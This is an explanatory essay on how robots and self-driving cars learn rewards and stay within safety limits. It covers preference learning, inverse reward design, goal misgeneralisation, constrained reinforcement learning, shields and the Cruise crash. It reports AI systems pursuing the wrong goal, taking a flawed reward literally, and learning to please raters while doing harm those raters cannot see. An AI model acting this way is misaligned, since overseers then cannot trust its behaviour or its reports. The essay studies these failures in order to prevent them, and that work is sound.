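Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) outlines the main versions. The earliest searched for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A later version, which mostly replaced it, assumes that people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

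Suppose drivers stuck behind a cyclist wait 90% of the time when the delay is 20 seconds and 50% of the time when it is 40 seconds, and otherwise squeeze past. Let c be how much they dislike each second of delay and w how much they dislike squeezing past. The odds of waiting for d seconds are then e^(w − cd) to 1.

The odds that a driver will wait 40 seconds are even, so w = 40c. The odds for 20 seconds are 9 to 1, so w − 20c = log 9 ≈ 2.2. This gives c ≈ 0.11 and w ≈ 4.4. No designer chose either number, and the car can use them to predict that 10% of drivers would wait 60 seconds.

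The car could copy the drivers, but it would also copy their inconsistency. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward is more useful than a copy of people's behaviour when the robot has to outperform them or work somewhere new. A car that maximises this reward always waits when the delay is under 40 seconds and always squeezes past when it is longer. This threshold reflects the drivers' trade-off, and cyclists might choose a different one.

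### Choosing between two drives

People can often recognise good driving that they couldn't demonstrate. In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two short clips and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the current reward model gives to the two clips. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices more probable.

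Suppose the model subtracts 2 points for each minute of delay and 1 point for each metre by which the car passes too close to a cyclist. In drive A the car waits for a minute, which scores −2. In drive B it passes 0.7 m too close, which scores −0.7. The model gives A a 21% chance of being preferred, but the person picks A.

Each weight now changes in proportion to the model's prediction error, 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, and to the difference between the clips on that feature. With a learning rate of 1, the penalty for delay falls by 0.79 × 1, to 1.21 per minute, and the penalty for closeness rises by 0.79 × 0.7, to 1.55 per metre. Drive A now scores −1.21 and drive B −1.09, so the model gives A a 47% chance.

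The update also changes how the model scores drives that nobody has compared. Before the update, a 30-second wait scored −1 and passing half a metre too close scored −0.5, so passing ranked higher. Afterwards, the wait scores −0.61 and the close pass scores −0.78, so waiting ranks higher.

### Adding comparisons to a simple written reward

A robot that starts with no reward may do little worth comparing. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a simple written reward and adds a correction learned from comparisons. In the paper's car example, the written reward might give −1 for getting too near an obstacle and 10 for reaching the destination, and the car would learn things like a safe speed from the comparisons.

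They tested the method on simulated robots, mostly with a program making the choices according to a hidden true reward. In one task a robot arm had to press a button. These are its success rates when the program's answers were unreliable:

| Answers | Comparisons alone | With a hand-written reward | With a reward written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, mainly on close calls | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
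| 10% wrong at random | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| 15% wrong at random | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |

(The first row uses a different underlying learning method from the other two.)

The team also moved policies from simulation to a real arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and taking it to a target, the arm succeeded in 95% of attempts after 800,000 steps of simulated training. The written part of the reward covered only moving the hand closer to the cube. When trained with comparisons alone, the arm never succeeded at this task. On the easier tasks of reaching and pushing, both methods ended with success rates of 90% or more. A program made the comparisons in these tests too. In a separate simulated task, where five volunteers answered 400 queries, the written reward again sped up learning.

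Comparisons can correct even a very bad written reward. When the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward, the simulated arm still learned to press the button every time, though on another task the reversed reward made it learn more slowly than with comparisons alone. The correction is limited to 1 point per step in either direction, so a large error that occurs rarely could be too big to cancel, even though the researchers scale down written rewards that vary a lot.

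### Rewards written by language models

For the last column of the table, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of each task and the simulator's source code, minus the official reward, and asked it to write one. They took five answers, kept the one that ran best and never revised it. On the simulated arm tasks where the robot knew the positions of objects, this reward was the best of the three kinds of starting reward they tried. On the walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with a hand-written reward for keeping the torso upright.

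For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 produced this:

reward = speed term + 0.5 × upright term + 0.5 × height term

GPT-5 chose the right quantities, but its reward adds two terms, each worth at most 1, so a robot that stands still at the right height earns half the maximum. The official reward multiplies the posture score by a score for speed, so standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum.

GPT-5's speed term also gives almost no help to a robot that is just starting to learn. The term peaks at 1 m/s and falls so steeply that a robot moving at 0.25 m/s earns about 0.01 points for its speed. And it penalises walking faster than 1 m/s, which isn't a mistake in this task.

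The language model supplied useful general knowledge about what matters in walking but got the trade-offs between the parts wrong. A reward for driving could have the same flaw. If it added points for lane position to points for progress, a parked car could get half the total just by being correctly positioned in its lane. The walker is one example from one prompt, but the automated reward revisions described earlier also produced high-scoring behaviour that people judged unnatural.

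The language model also depends on what the robot can measure. In two arm tasks, the robot saw only images and knew where the object had started, but not its current position. GPT-5's reward could therefore use only the starting positions and the target. Robots trained on that reward alone almost never succeeded, while robots that also learned from comparisons solved both tasks.

A vision model could choose between clips instead of a person, and its answers would go into the same formula. The table shows roughly how much random errors would matter, but a vision model's errors might not be random. If it regularly missed cyclists at night, it would keep making the same mistake about those drives, and collecting more of its answers wouldn't help.

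### Rewards and goals written by non-experts

The people who write objectives for robots may not be engineers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked 15 people to watch videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving taxi, and to write an objective that would produce each behaviour. The participants wrote objectives in two forms. A goal listed facts that should be true at the end, while a reward gave points for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true.

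Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards. People often included intermediate steps in the goal, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. A goal that lists such steps can be impossible to satisfy if taken literally, whereas a reward can give points for steps along the way.

This gap largely disappeared when the researchers changed the task. With five new participants and videos that pointed out when a fact stopped being true, 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In another version, with 15 people and points for facts alone, 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. A separate group of 15 people picked the video that matched a given objective, and they chose correctly 42 out of 45 times for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards.

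Still, 87% of participants in the main study said goals were easier to specify than rewards. Writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, and writing a reward took 149. The studies used small groups and small tasks, with six or seven facts and no element of chance. Although nothing unforeseen could happen in these tasks, more than half of the objectives of both kinds in the main study were wrong.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

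A person who read "holding the suitcase" in a list of goals would probably realise that it was a step towards another goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots interpret rewards similarly, as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass, and she considers only grass and dirt when writing the reward. The robot is later used somewhere with lava. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot, taking that value literally, drives in.

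Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a given reward if it produces behaviour she would like in the environment she had in mind. Her true reward is one that, in the words of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), she "knows implicitly", so she needn't be able to write it down. As a formula,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour)

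where "resulting behaviour" means what the robot does in Alice's environment when it follows the written reward. The number β says how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards.

Suppose Alice's test lawn has a dirt path of six steps and a grass shortcut of four. She can write "avoid grass", which sends the robot along the path, or "ignore grass", which sends it along the shortcut. Each step costs 1 point. The robot considers four possible true rewards, in which grass either costs an extra point per step or is harmless, and lava either costs 100 points or is harmless. With β = 1:

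| Possible true reward | Dirt path | Grass shortcut | Chance that Alice writes "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass bad, lava harmless | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| Grass bad, lava bad | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| Grass harmless, lava harmless | −6 | −4 | 12% |
| Grass harmless, lava bad | −6 | −4 | 12% |

Alice writes "avoid grass". If the robot initially considered all four equally likely, it now assigns 44% to each of the first two and 6% to each of the last two. It has learned that she probably dislikes grass, but it still considers lava as likely to be bad as harmless, because her test lawn had none.

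The robot now reaches a place where it can take four steps through lava or ten around it on dirt. If lava is harmless, going through scores −4 and going around scores −10. If lava is bad, going through scores −104. A cautious planner compares the worst cases, −104 and −10, and goes around.

Averaging over the possibilities would give the same answer here, but it can fail. If the robot had started with only a 1% probability that lava was bad, crossing it would score −5 on average, and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case.

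Worst-case planning can also fail, because it compares scores across different versions of the reward. Suppose we add 200 points to every route's score in the version where lava is bad. Going around is still much better in that version, scoring 190 against 96 for going through. But both routes now have their worst scores in the other version, −4 for going through and −10 for going around, so the robot drives into the lava. The researchers therefore measure every possible reward from a common reference point. In their tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in the design environment.

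In simple simulated grids, the method reliably avoided lava. It also avoided lava in a harder version where the robot had raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. Finding a reward that matched the resulting behaviour was then harder, and the method still had to estimate how uncertain that reward was. The experiments did not test rewards written by real designers, whose mistakes may not follow the pattern the formula assumes.

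A car could apply the same reasoning to the flooded lane. If it knew that its designers had written "minimise travel time" with dry roads in mind, it would be unsure about standing water and take the main road. But it would be just as wary of unfamiliar things that are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. On a busy road, the car may also have no familiar option, because stopping in front of a duck chase would be new to it as well.

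### Different rewards, same behaviour

Each of these methods needs a way to choose between rewards that fit the evidence equally well. Ng and Russell discussed this problem in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest case is a constant reward. If every route earns 5 points, any route a driver takes is optimal, so the reward fits whatever the driver does.

The noisy-choice model rules this case out, because drivers who didn't care would wait half the time rather than 90% of it. Some other ambiguities are harmless, since adding 5 points to every route's score, or doubling every score, leaves the best route unchanged. Others disappear with more observation. If a driver slows down outside a school with speed bumps, we can't tell whether she cares about the children or her car's suspension until we watch her outside a school without bumps.

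More observation helps less when people make mistakes. Suppose the drivers behind the cyclist expect every delay to be half as long as it turns out to be. They are willing to wait 20 seconds but end up waiting 40. The same record of their driving now implies a penalty of 0.22 per second of delay, and a car that served their goals would squeeze past after 20 seconds instead of 40. Watching the same drivers for another year wouldn't reveal whether they underestimate delays or are willing to wait 40 seconds.

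Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Take a driver who always leaves cyclists 80 cm. She may mind being so close but misjudge the gap, she may judge it correctly and not mind, or she may have no preferences and just drive that way. Even a perfect record of what she would do in every situation is consistent with all three explanations.

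Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any reward and planner that explain the driver's behaviour must together generate it, so their description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. An explanation that says she has no preferences and then lists what she does is about as short as possible.

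An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to identify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account would have to include the size of that effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

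We can't even tell a goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour. Suppose we start with a reasonable account of the driver and reverse her reward, so that she hates arriving safely, but also have her planner always aim for the lowest score. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer.

Part of the argument is less certain than the rest. Program length depends on the programming language, so the researchers have to restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer than trivial ones, and support this with examples. But the reversed driver needs only two minus signs, so I expect the argument about it to hold in any ordinary language.

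In practice, nobody thinks that drivers hate arriving safely. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people can judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, when the same theorem applies to them. They conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation alone. For driving, these might include that drivers don't want to crash and that someone looking at a phone makes more mistakes. These mild assumptions would rule out the absurd explanations, but they wouldn't settle whether 20 or 40 seconds is right. That takes specific knowledge of how people misjudge delays.

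### Features missing from the reward model

The reward model also needs a way to represent whatever people care about. Suppose two drives have the same delay and distance, but in one the car frightens the woman in the wheelchair, so a person prefers the other. If the reward model includes only delay and distance, it gives both drives the same score and predicts a 50% chance that the person will prefer each one. Asking the person again doesn't change the model's weights, because the update depends on the differences in delay and distance, which are both zero.

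A learned reward can also suffer from the problem of omitted attributes. Designers still have to give the model access to something like the woman's reaction, but they don't have to decide how much it matters. A neural network that sees the whole scene might learn to use that feature without designers specifying it. It might also learn to rely on something that merely occurs alongside fright in the examples, such as a wheelchair.

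Inverse reward design has the same limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that knows terrain only by its colour values and considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those values. Probably none of those rewards describes what Alice wants, so even careful inference won't find one that does.

### Asking for more than a choice

One response is to ask people for more information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats all of them as evidence about a single true reward. Designers of a taxi could write one reward for a dry road and another for a flooded one, without needing a formula that handles both. The second reward would then provide information about water. The method still covers only environments that the designers thought of.

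People can also say why they prefer one drive to another. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues tried this with a driving game seen from above in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026). They trained a world model, a learned simulator of the game, on 600 recorded episodes. A person drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose, and then compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives. For each pair, the person first said whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass and the kerb. The person said which clip was better only if both were safe.

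The answers about safety carried more weight. If only one clip was safe, training pushed the predicted probability of preferring it towards 100%. If both were safe, the target for the faster one was 75%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% preference corresponds to a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1 points, whereas no finite difference gives 100%. Training therefore kept widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips after the gap between fast and slow ones had stopped growing.

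Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, whether their training excluded ties (p = 0.0036) or allowed them (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for bends where the others sometimes slid off. But it also scored significantly lower for covering new track than the version with ties (p = 0.0058). The extra questions lengthened the whole set from 62 minutes to about 66.

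Kazantzidis and colleagues say they prove that reward models trained this way put safety first. Their argument establishes only that safety answers have a stronger effect on the model when its predictions are uncertain, and their experiments are better evidence for the original claim. People still set the weights. In a version with potholes, lowering the label for grass from 100% to 95% made the car hit almost no potholes but drive on the grass more often. In a version with other cars as well, lowering the label for collisions also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

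The method also depends on accurate answers about safety. The car's driving got only slightly worse when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs where both clips were safe, but it broke down when they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip. A second person who judged the same clips disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs involving safety that both had answered. But both people had skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the simulator had garbled the picture and others because they were debatable cases, which a car on a real road can't skip.

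### Asking in new situations

The cautious robot at the edge of the lava could also ask Alice. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as part of inverse reward design, in which the system finds the states where it is very uncertain about the reward and asks the user about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be key to dealing with faulty objectives.

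Suppose the robot loses 1 point for asking Alice, and it thinks there is only a 1% chance that lava is bad. It asks, then drives through the lava if she says it is harmless and goes around if she says it isn't. Its average score is −1 + 0.99 × (−4) + 0.01 × (−10) = −5.06. That is almost as good as driving straight in, without the risk, and much better than always going around.

A robot that planned strictly for the worst case would never ask Alice about lava. In the worst case, she says that lava is bad and the robot goes around it anyway, so asking only lowers its total from −10 to −11. The designers would have to give it another reason to ask, such as weighing the average benefit of asking while ruling out any plan that enters unknown terrain without an answer.

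A moving car has less time to wait for a person's answer than a robot at the edge of a lava field, and many cars may request help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. Designers can avoid some of these problems by asking people about simulated floods and mudslides before deployment, but only for hazards they think to simulate. People can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin, so the car should treat an answer as evidence about the goal and remain somewhat uncertain.

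## Learned behaviour in new situations and fixed limits on it

A robot can pursue the wrong goal even if its reward is right and it has learned to earn plenty of it, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. If two goals earn the same reward in every situation the robot meets in training, it may learn either one, and its designers may not find out which until the two goals require different actions.

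Suppose a car practises at simulated traffic lights, earning 10 points for crossing on green and losing 100 for crossing on red. Traffic is heavy and law-abiding, so there is always a car ahead that stops on red and goes on green. Obeying the signal and copying the car ahead therefore produce almost the same driving. They differ at perhaps one light in 1,000, when the car ahead crosses just before the light changes and the learner follows it through on red. Ignoring delays, a car that obeys the signal averages 10 points per light, and one that copies the car ahead averages 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89. Random variation in training can easily hide such a small difference, and a large vehicle may be easier to learn from than a small coloured light.

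If the car moves to a city where the leader's behaviour doesn't match the signal at 30% of lights, the follower averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23 points per light. It still steers, brakes and keeps its distance as well as before.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments to demonstrate this in deep reinforcement learning used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

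The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The agent's value function had also gone wrong, but in a different way. It gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though its value function gave the highest value to the spot just before it. The policy had learned something like "go right" and the value function something like "be at the wall", although the reward was based on neither. Engineers who inspected only the value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

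In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so collecting every key made sense. After training, when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

### Which goal the robot learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually had more influence in their mazes. Designers therefore can't rely on a simple rule to predict which feature a network will pick up.

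Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross. Most of the agents were trained on one object and then another. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training had required this. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest.

Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new features. Similarly, a car that first learned to follow other vehicles on open roads, then practised at traffic lights with a vehicle always in front, might learn little about the lights. This is a guess based on results from small mazes, but it suggests that designers need to know a car's whole training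 history, including the stages before its final reward.

The same ambiguity arises when people supply the evidence about the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a person would give. A car trained on accurate ratings could learn to drive well or to drive in ways that raters approve of. These differ when the car does harm that the raters can't see.

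### Training on the situations that tell goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when ordinary training can leave a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. If situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour make up a share of training no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can still meet that threshold. It loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average return falls by no more than ε.

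The proposed remedy is to choose training situations by regret, which is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in that situation. At an ordinary light, a car that follows the vehicle ahead has zero regret. If it follows that vehicle through a red light, it scores −100 where 10 was possible, a regret of 110. Training that keeps replaying high-regret situations will therefore repeat this case often. In theory, if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is also within ε of the best possible, provided every situation that arises there was available for training.

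In tests on three maze games, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In one of the games that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The best method succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it calculated regret with an algorithm that could solve each maze exactly, and no such algorithm exists for city driving. When the same method had to estimate the best possible return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests.

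The remedy also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situation and a reward that is correct in that situation. If no simulated driver runs a red light, the trainer has no such case to replay unless it can edit a scene to create one.

Engineers can also try to inspect what the robot has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees and applies them to a game whose goal is always in the top right corner. If a tree tested the robot's position but never the goal's, engineers could see before deployment that the policy ignores where the goal is. Such a mistake is much harder to find by reading a large neural network.

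### Wrong reward, lost skill or wrong goal

A car that crosses on red may have any of these faults:

| Fault | What happens | Score under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The car drives round the end of the stop line, where the reward has no penalty | High |
| Lost skill | The car skids over the line on ice, which it never practised on | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The car follows its leader over the line, in full control | Low |

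Some of the cars trained on the map of Tartu had the fault in the first row. Langosco and colleagues explain that engineers can detect a wrong reward by using the training reward to score the bad behaviour. If the score is high, the reward is at fault. If it is low, engineers still have to work out whether the system is pursuing a wrong goal or has lost its skill.

To judge whether a robot was pursuing a goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of its path, that it was heading for a particular place or that it was following an arbitrary set of moves. In a small grid, the method assigned a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed to a robot that went to where its goal used to be, and 7% to a robot that got lost when its starting position changed. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

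Diagnosing the fault correctly matters because fixing one fault can make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that a better model of how the environment behaves may reduce failures of skill but help a robot pursue a wrong goal more competently. Similarly, a better planner made the car with the wrong objective more likely to enter the flooded lane.

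### Constrained reinforcement learning

Designers who can't be sure what a car has learned can still put limits on it. In constrained reinforcement learning, they give it a cost signal as well as a reward, and training looks for a policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ₊₁] subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cₜ₊₁] ≤ d

where C is the cost, E is the average over what might happen and d is the most cost the designers will accept. With a cost of 1 for each collision and no discounting, d is the acceptable number of collisions per trip.

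Suppose a car can drive gently for 10 points a trip and crash once every 100,000 trips, drive normally for 12 points and crash once every 10,000, or drive fast for 15 points and crash once every 1,000. If the limit d is one crash per 10,000 trips, normal driving is the best choice. A fixed penalty of 5,000 points per crash also makes normal driving best. But if rain doubles all the risks, the car with the fixed penalty keeps driving normally and crashes once every 5,000 trips. A constrained learner that trains in the rain raises its penalty while its crash rate is above d. Once the penalty passes about 11,100 points, gentle driving scores better than normal driving. The designers had to choose an acceptable crash rate, but they didn't have to work out which penalty would produce it.

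The limit applies to an average, so if the cost is the number of seconds spent too close to a pedestrian and d is 1 second per trip, a car can spend 50 seconds too close on one trip and none on the next 49 and still meet it. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, note that a sum can't guarantee that every state is safe, because good moments can compensate for bad ones. They use a value function that tracks the worst moment ahead instead of the total.

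During training, the car may also break the limit many times before it learns to respect it. A shield can step in earlier.

### One decision by a shield

A shield is a separate program that checks each action a driver proposes and replaces any that are too dangerous. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built one for a self-parking car. A policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled the pedals and steering to follow a planned path, and the shield could override the pedals.

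Suppose the car is rolling forward, a pedestrian is a few metres ahead and the policy selects acceleration. The shield rounds their positions to the nearest 2 m and the car's speed to the nearest 2 m/s to match them to a state in its model. It then looks up the best achievable chance of avoiding a collision over the next few steps after each action. Say this is 90% for accelerating, 97% for coasting and 99.5% for braking. The designers have set a threshold of 0.98, so an action is allowed only if its chance is at least 0.98 times the highest one, or about 97.5%. Accelerating and coasting both fall below this, so the shield brakes. The process repeats at the next step.

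Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always passes. But if the best action offered only a 50% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield would also allow one that offered 49%. The permitted risk can build up over several steps too. A driver that always took the riskiest allowed action could lose 2% of its remaining chance at each step, leaving about 82% of its original chance after ten steps. A stricter threshold would slow this loss but make the shield intervene more often.

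Designers can also use a shield during training. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield calculates the risk of every action in every state beforehand and removes the unsafe actions from the agent's choices. In one world, where another character chases the agent, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal because it didn't have to discover by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

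### Effects on collisions and progress

The parking tests compared the shield with a conventional automatic emergency brake in 20 simulated scenes with pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds:

| Average | Emergency brake | Shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Distance still to go | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |
| Use of the brake pedal, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
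| Jerk, a measure of discomfort | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |

The shield gave a smoother ride, and combining it with the emergency brake slowed the car down. The shield's 0.4 m lead in progress is too small to mean much, because the distance varied by about 5 m from scene to scene. Cano Córdoba doesn't report collision counts, so we can't tell from these tests how many crashes the shield prevented.

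He also tested stricter shields in CARLA, the driving simulator that the Tartu team used. These shields assume the worst about other road users instead of estimating probabilities. No collisions occurred in any of the tests, although he had made the simulator's standard driver, which was not a learned one, deliberately reckless. When information about the other car arrived up to 1.5 seconds late, the shield had to intervene sooner and for longer. In a simpler grid world, where a robot collected treasure while avoiding a child, a similar delay of three steps cut the robot's score from 50 to 30.

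*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) shows the trade-off between collisions and progress more clearly. Its simulated cars learned to join a platoon, a line of automated vehicles driving close together. Without a penalty for risky manoeuvres in their reward, they crashed relatively often in heavy traffic. The researchers added a shield that allowed a lane change only if the car was at least 2 seconds from a collision. Collisions fell to 0.1% or less because the cars abandoned the attempts that would have ended in a crash. Abandoning an attempt is better than crashing, but the shield did not make the cars any better at joining platoons.

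Fixed limits can reduce collisions without eliminating them. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a cost limit with a shield and reports fewer collisions than all the methods it was compared with. It reports 2 collisions in 400 runs in medium traffic, which is a rate of 0.005, but it also gives the rate as 0.05. The researchers suggest that better settings for the cost terms, the cost limit and the number of steps the shield looks ahead might reduce collisions further.

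### What the limits need in advance

Someone has to define which states count as unsafe. In one of the CARLA tests, a state is unsafe only if the car is within 5 m of a pedestrian and moving at more than 2 m/s, so a car that rolls into someone at walking pace counts as safe. The definition may also omit the fault that matters. For example, a shield against hitting pedestrians won't stop a car from following the car ahead through a red light at an empty crossing.

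A shield also needs a model of the environment dynamics, even if the driver it protects learned without one. The CARLA model assumes a deliberately low braking deceleration of 2 m/s². The true figure may be even lower on ice, and the guarantee then fails, as it does in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In the parking model, pedestrians are equally likely to move in any direction at each step, so a child running towards the car's path is as likely to turn back as to keep going. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the behaviour of his stricter shields is undefined when the world departs from their model.

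Finally, the car needs a safe action to fall back on. The parking system runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and allows only actions that every shield permits. In principle, the car might have to accelerate to avoid one person and brake to avoid another, which would leave it with no allowed action. This never happened in the tests, because hard braking is usually safe at parking speeds.

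Some robots cannot stay safe by stopping. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues worked with a simulated drone and a cart balancing a pole, both of which fail if they do nothing, so they trained a safety policy in advance. Before each step, the system estimates the chance that this policy could still rescue the robot, and gives the policy control if the chance looks too low. This replaces a fixed fallback with a learned one, which could also fail in a new situation.

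### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report came out in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its planned response was to move out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't keep track of her.

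Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a minor crash, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another one. Here, staying still would have been much safer. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after crashes like this one. But that can also be unsafe if a car has stopped on a railway crossing or in the way of firefighters, as some did in the San Francisco blackout. The right fallback depends on the situation, which Cruise's software had misjudged.

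Training may offer little help with this. For many of the simulated cars described earlier, including CaRL's, the attempt ends when they collide with something. They get no experience of what comes next, and neither reward nor cost distinguishes a car that stays put from one that drives on with somebody underneath.

### What a safety argument documents

A safety argument sets out why developers believe a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method for building these arguments about machine learning to robots that learn from reward. Developers first write down where the robot will operate and what safety requires there. They then document how they will train and test it, including the choice of simulator and what ends an attempt. A log records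 the design of the policy, the reward and any cost function. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.

Imrie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle on no more than 10% and spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones:

| | Developers' tests | Independent tests | Tests starting near the obstacle |
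|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should reconsider its training and test plans.

Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate of 58%. The requirement about unsafe zones appears to cover every mission, but the table gives an average, so some missions could be far above 20 steps. Both problems would be visible in an argument that set each requirement beside the exact measurement used to support it.

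Developers continue the documentation after the policy goes into the full system by keeping a log of erroneous behaviour. For a learned driver, the log has to cover sequences of states and actions, because a bad action may result from a choice made much earlier. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that has learned always to drive in reverse, which might earn full reward and still endanger its load.

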